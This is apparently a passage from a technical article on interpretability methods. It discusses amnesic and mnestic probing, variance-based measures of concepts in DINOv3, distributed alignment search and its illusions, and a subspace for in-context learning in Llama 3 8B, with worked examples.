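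The last row of the table supports this suspicion. After the erasure, a linear probe for the answer was right only 40.6% of the time, but the model's own classifier was right 78.2% of the time on the same edited representation, so the answer was still available to the model. Rozanova and colleagues describe the model's final layer as linear. If the whole classifier were linear, it would itself be a successful linear probe for the supposedly erased answer. Either the new probe missed a direction that still worked, or the classifier used nonlinear information, which it could have done if it had the nonlinear hidden layer of RoBERTa's usual classifier.

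Rozanova and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that the probes found. The model's accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the answer or for the two properties combined, and nearly as steeply for the relation between the phrases. For the context property, it rose barely faster than with random directions.

This control also needs many random draws, because as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy. A simple case suggests how this can happen. Suppose the two classes have means c and −c, and the model answers according to the sign of the projection onto c. After a projection P onto any subspace, the score for the first mean is

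$$cPc^\top = \lVert cP\rVert^2$$

The score for one mean is positive and the score for the other is negative, unless the subspace is exactly perpendicular to c. Without noise, even one random direction would give the right answer. So success with a few directions doesn't show that the model normally depends on those particular directions.

### How much of a representation a concept fills

The share of the representation's variance that a concept explains is sometimes a tempting substitute for use. A linear probe alone says little about this share, since probes can also read concepts from random networks. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore reverse the regression and predict the representation from the concept's values z:

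$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat x(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where μ is the average representation. They applied this to DINOv3, an image network, using drawings of four people and two animals in varying positions. Linear probes read the 12 position coordinates with an average R squared of 0.88. But together those 12 coordinates explained only about 0.18 of the representation's variance, compared with 0.02 in an untrained copy.

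Because the positions consist of 12 numbers, linear predictions from them can vary in at most 12 dimensions and cannot explain more variance than the 12 leading principal components. In one drawing style, these components explained 61% of the variance and the positions explained 21%, or about a third of the maximum. In the untrained copy, the positions explained 5% of the maximum for that copy.

Kutluozen and colleagues call a representation a linear world model of some factors if most of its variance is linear in them. They propose two more tests, the transfer between drawing styles described earlier and a check of whether the leading principal components follow the factors. In that check, DINOv3 needed 17 components to capture 90% of the variance that positions could predict, while untrained copies needed 55 to 59. DINOv3 did better than untrained networks on all three tests but fell well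 short of a linear world model.

Readability and variance can change in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 network, the probes' R squared rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance explained by the positions fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

Variance doesn't measure use either. Temperature explains 30% of the total variance of the three thermometers whether a model reads one of them, two or none. A concept with a tiny share of the variance can also be the only one the model uses. Suppose one coordinate holds N with a variance of 100, another holds S with a variance of 0.01, and the next layer reads only the second. Then only S affects that layer's output, even though it has just 0.01% of the variance.

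Weight decay can make the information a network uses account for more of the variance in its activations, because reading a coordinate with little variance takes large weights, which weight decay discourages. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, a network learned to report two hidden numbers. Those numbers explained 0.78 of the variance without weight decay and 0.99 with it, though probes read them perfectly in both cases. DINOv3 was not trained to report positions, so the same may not have happened there.

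### Searching for the used subspace

A probe's direction comes from predicting a label, so it need not match what the network reads. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search, which looks for the subspace through interchanges instead:

1. Write down a simple causal model of the task and choose one of its variables. For the sum a + b + c, this could be the intermediate result a + b.
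2. For many pairs of inputs, work out the correct output if that variable took its value from the second input.
3. Choose a number of directions k and start with a random subspace of that size.
4. Exchange the representations within the subspace, and adjust the subspace by gradient descent until the network gives the outputs from step 2. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Score the subspace on new pairs.

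The researcher can repeat this for several values of k and report the smallest k that scores nearly as well as larger values. A later version learns the subspace's size as well as its orientation. Because the score comes from the network's behaviour, this k is much closer than an erasure count to the number of dimensions the network uses.

The search can still succeed with a direction that the network doesn't normally use in its computation. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Makelov and colleagues' warning that patching a subspace can steer behaviour without identifying the subspace that the original computation used.

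Two coordinates are enough to produce the effect. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 for every input. Take x = (−1, 0) and x′ = (1, 0), and exchange only the part along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The difference (2, 0) has a projection of 1.41 onto this direction, so

$$\tilde x = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1)$$

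The second coordinate is now 1, which never happens with real inputs, and the output changes. Exchanging either coordinate alone has no effect. Exchanging both gives (1, 0), which also has no effect because the second coordinate is still 0. So one direction seems to control the concept even though the plane that contains it does not.

In this example, exchanging the whole layer would expose the problem, because the output would not change. But if a third coordinate really carried the concept, the full exchange would change the output too, and this test would miss the problem. A more specific check is to drop the part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Here that leaves (0, 1), and the effect disappears.

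Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The two-coordinate example still holds, but a subspace that fails the check may still be meaningful.

A good interchange score is also only part of what one would want. If we split each representation into the part inside the subspace and the rest, there are four conditions to test:

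- The part inside is enough to determine which value of the concept the model expresses.
- The rest has no influence on that value.
- The rest preserves everything else that the model predicts.
- The part inside has no influence on anything else once the value of the concept is fixed.

Correlated concepts complicate the second condition. In the earlier example, where the scores for language (S) and gender (N) were correlated, N still predicted language after erasure had removed S. A researcher can remove this correlation by combining the S of one text with the N of another text chosen at random. N then carries no information about language, so one direction is enough. However, some of the recombined representations may be unlike any the model normally produces.

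### A subspace for in-context learning

Tang and colleagues applied interchanges to in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list 12 countries with their capitals and then name another country. They used 34 relations like the one between a country and its capital. For comparison, they made corrupted prompts in which the examples no longer followed a single relation.

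At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, they computed the cross-covariance between the representations and the output weights of the correct answers. They kept the fewest leading directions that held 98% of the sum of squared singular values, which was 68 to 73 directions out of 4,096. They then copied the part of the representation in this subspace from a run with the intact prompt into a run with the corrupted one.

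| Part copied from the intact run | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Everything | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The subspace's dimension alone does not explain this. In another test, the researchers intervened on a subspace to try to make the model switch from one relation to another. This worked in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same dimension, and 3.3% with a subspace learned from an unrelated task. The last two rates are about the same as with no intervention.

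The rest of the representation also contains useful information, however. When Tang and colleagues copied parts of the representation from a run with 12 examples into a run with none, copying the learned subspace gave about 66% accuracy and copying the rest gave 58%, compared with 75% for the full prompt. So how much the subspace seems to leave out depends on the comparison.

The accuracy figures also leave some doubt about what the 73 directions represent. The method chose them for their covariance with the weights of the correct answers, at a layer close to the output. In the main test, both runs concerned the same query, so the copied part may contain the answer as well as the relation. Copying from a prompt about a different country would help to separate the two. The subspace would carry the relation if the model then named the capital of the country in its own prompt, or the answer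 if it named the other country's capital. Representations within the subspace cluster by relation much more clearly than the full representations do, which is some evidence that the subspace carries the relation.

The number of directions was fairly stable. It fell from 69 to between 61 and 62 as the researchers used more data to estimate the subspace, and stayed between 68 and 74 as they varied the number of examples in the prompt. The same rule selected 45 directions in Qwen2.5 7B. On a task where Llama had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish, the rule selected 92 directions, but copying them restored only 40.5% of the lost accuracy.

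Tang and colleagues warn that these results do not imply a single true rank, because the measured rank depends on the estimator and the 98% threshold. In the interchange, 73 directions restore most of the lost accuracy, but a smaller set might do the same.

### Metric, threshold and training

Interventions avoid some of the problems caused by the choice of coordinates. Suppose a model reads X through the weights M. After an invertible change of coordinates A, it reads XA through A⁻¹M, which has the same rank as M. Orthogonal projection onto the column space of A⁻¹M then works as projection onto the column space of M did in the original coordinates. The used dimension is therefore the same in all coordinates for a linear reader and exact interchanges.

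This changes if the intervention must also leave other behaviour unchanged. Suppose a model has two outputs, one that reads S and one that reads N. In the coordinates (S, N), exchanging the first coordinate changes only the first output. In the coordinates (S + N, N), the model reads S with the weights (1, −1) and N with (0, 1). An orthogonal exchange along (1, −1) gives the first output the right value but also shifts N by minus half the change in S.

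Adding more directions doesn't help, because the projection would have to leave (1, −1) unchanged and send (0, 1) to zero. An orthogonal projection can do both only if the two vectors are at right angles, and these aren't. An oblique edit can do it with one direction, by measuring the change in S with (1, −1) and adding it along (1, 0). So if an intervention must be selective, the choice of metric matters again.

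Amnesic probing depends on the metric even without this requirement, because it relies on iterative projection. For the model that reads only the third thermometer, one round of erasure in the original units lowers the R squared between its reading and the temperature from 0.20 to 0.11. In units where each thermometer's noise has a variance of 1, one round lowers the R squared to zero. For a model that reads only the first thermometer, one round in the original units leaves a third of the temperature signal with the opposite sign, so its reading would fall as the room warmed.

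The choice of threshold matters whenever an intervention's effect grows gradually with the number of directions. For example, suppose each squared singular value is 10% smaller than the one before. It then takes 22 directions to capture 90% of their total, 38 to capture 98% and 44 to capture 99%. There is also no sharp cutoff when Joseph and colleagues steer a ball's decoded heading in video models, so the number of directions depends on how large an error one accepts.

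Using training to search for directions adds two sources of error. One direction in 4,096 coordinates has 4,095 free parameters, so a search over a few hundred pairs can find one that works on those pairs by chance. Testing on new pairs guards against this. Gradient descent can also stop at a poor solution, and the researcher may then conclude that k directions are too few when a better choice of k directions would have been enough. Running the search from several random starts makes this less likely.

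The count also depends on which outputs the researcher tests. In the model that uses a different thermometer for each of its two outputs, a researcher who tests only the first output will find a used dimension of 1, and one who tests both will find 2. A language model has thousands of possible outputs and many tasks, so a measurement of its used dimension for a concept applies only to the behaviour tested.
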